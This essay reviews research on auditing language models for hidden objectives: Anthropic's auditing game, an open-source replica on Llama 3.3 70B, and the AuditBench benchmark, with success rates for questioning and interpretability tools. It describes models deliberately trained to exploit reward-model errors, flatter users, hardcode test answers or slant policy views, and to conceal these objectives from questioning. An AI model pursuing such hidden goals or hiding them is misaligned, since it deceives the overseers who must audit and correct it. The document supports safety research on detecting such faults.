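Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test that Samuel Marks and others ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One team gave the model a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find it. The objective concerned reward models, which imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The first team trained Claude on documents claiming that reward models make 52 particular errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. Claude also began to exploit the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned to pursue high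 scores in general, not just 47 separate habits. The team also trained it never to admit to this objective.

The four auditing teams had varying levels of access to the model and a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, they learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the training data. Access to the model also varied, so the missing data may not fully explain the failure, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

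The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the small set of training documents about reward models. They could then read the list of reward models' errors or ask the model for it. The teams had tried chatting with the model, asking it to rate its own personality, writing the first words of its answers for it, and examining its internal features with a sparse autoencoder. The best team found the documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched the features that became active. One of them was most active on training documents about reward models' errors.

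The winning method therefore used the model's internals to find documents in its training data. This answered a question about training history that no method from a single group could have answered. It was not data attribution in the strict sense, because finding and reading a document doesn't measure its influence.

Anthropic then studied eight or nine techniques more systematically (its announcement gives both numbers). The winning method looked less impressive because an ordinary search for training documents similar in meaning to the researcher's sentence found the reward-model documents equally well, without looking inside the model. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems that misbehave, so a text search was enough to connect them.

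The sparse autoencoder did better when the starting point was the odd behaviour itself. An auditor who sees chocolate in an omelette recipe and searches the training data for similar text will find more recipes. But the internal features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward models' errors, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. This is stronger evidence than a match between texts, because it shows that the model uses the information. Only retraining could test what the model would have done without the documents, though in this case the designers already knew where the behaviour came from.

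Two other techniques bypassed the model's training in secrecy by changing its role. Having it write the user's side of the conversation revealed something about the errors in 1.2 per cent of samples, and having it complete a third-person statement about the assistant did so in 11.4 per cent. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, and both techniques failed almost completely on it after they had trained it to resist questioning.

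They also examined the replica with a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the reward-model documents. One of the 20 most active features responded both to those documents and wherever the model exploited an error, for instance by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. In the original Llama model, the same feature had been active mainly on chemistry and other technical text. An auditor who saw only a label based on that text could easily have overlooked the feature. The researchers ran no auditing game on the replica, so nobody knows whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

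### AuditBench

A test with four human teams is hard to repeat, because the participants know the answer afterwards. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers built each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. They trained the model either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on documents that described it, and then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train it not to admit to it.

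The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer models now outperform. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of target model and tool.

| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
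|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening is given, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the answers to the agent. Without a helper, the agent used the same techniques badly, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, it never tried that technique.

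Five tools read or changed activations: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, a method that decodes the model's intermediate predictions, and "activation oracles", models that describe activations in words. Their results depended heavily on how the hidden behaviour had been trained into the model. With the weaker secrecy training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models trained on documents, but made almost no difference for models trained on conversations. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

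These gains and losses roughly cancel, so across all 56 models the average tool of this kind did no better than plain chat. This is largely because honesty steering lowered the average. The other four tools must have averaged about 3 points above plain chat, still far below the best questioning tools. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best, and the sparse autoencoder added little.

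Some individual results were better than the average. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using plain chat. With the sparse autoencoder it found the behaviour in 8, because internal features about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two questioning tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the tools for reading internals helped the agent discover this. It found the behaviour when the model was asked to write the user's messages and invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

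This last case suggests why questioning did so well. When a model continues raw text or writes a user's message, it tends to reproduce the kind of text it saw in training. With a helper, text continuation succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two sets of models trained on documents, but it improved results far less on models trained on conversations. The best tool may have worked partly by recovering traces of the training data from the model, without access to that data.

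Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated at programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found internal features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools distracted the agent, such as steering models towards honesty, which often made them confess to faults they didn't have and gave the agent false leads to follow. A low score can therefore mean that a tool found nothing or that this agent could not interpret what it found, so the ranking might change with a better agent.

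AuditBench also sets a different task from the auditing game. An agent succeeds by naming what the model does, whereas the human teams had to explain why. Plain questioning is naturally better suited to finding a behaviour, since the behaviour appears in the outputs, and helps much less in finding which components or training documents produced it. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that auditors should begin by questioning a model in many ways, but weak evidence about what they should use to explain what they find. It also doesn't compare the three kinds of explanation, because none of its tools scored input features or searched the training data.

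### What implanted faults can show

Implanted faults give researchers a way to measure progress that the field otherwise lacks. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can count successes, repeat the test and compare tools on equal terms. In the auditing game, a simple text search matched the sparse autoencoder, which corrected a mistaken impression about the autoencoder.

It is much less clear that the results apply to faults nobody planted. In the auditing game, a small set of documents fully explained the planted fault, and Anthropic says auditors can't expect this in real life. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, which would make an implanted behaviour easier to find from the model's internals than one that emerged gradually. If so, failure on these models is stronger evidence against a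 tool than success is in its favour. The ranking of tools also changed with the training method, and nobody knows which method produces models most like those with real faults.

AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms. Every model had something to find, and the agent succeeded if one of its ten guesses was right. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has nobody to check the guesses. Adebayo and colleagues included models without the fault, and so discovered that feature attribution could raise a false alarm. Adding unmodified models to AuditBench would show which tools lead an agent to wrongly flag a harmless model, and honesty steering would be an obvious one to check.

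The researchers who built the replica say Anthropic has since used lessons from the auditing game in audits of models it releases. This is some evidence of practical value, but a released model's flaws aren't known in advance, so there is no way to check what the auditors missed.
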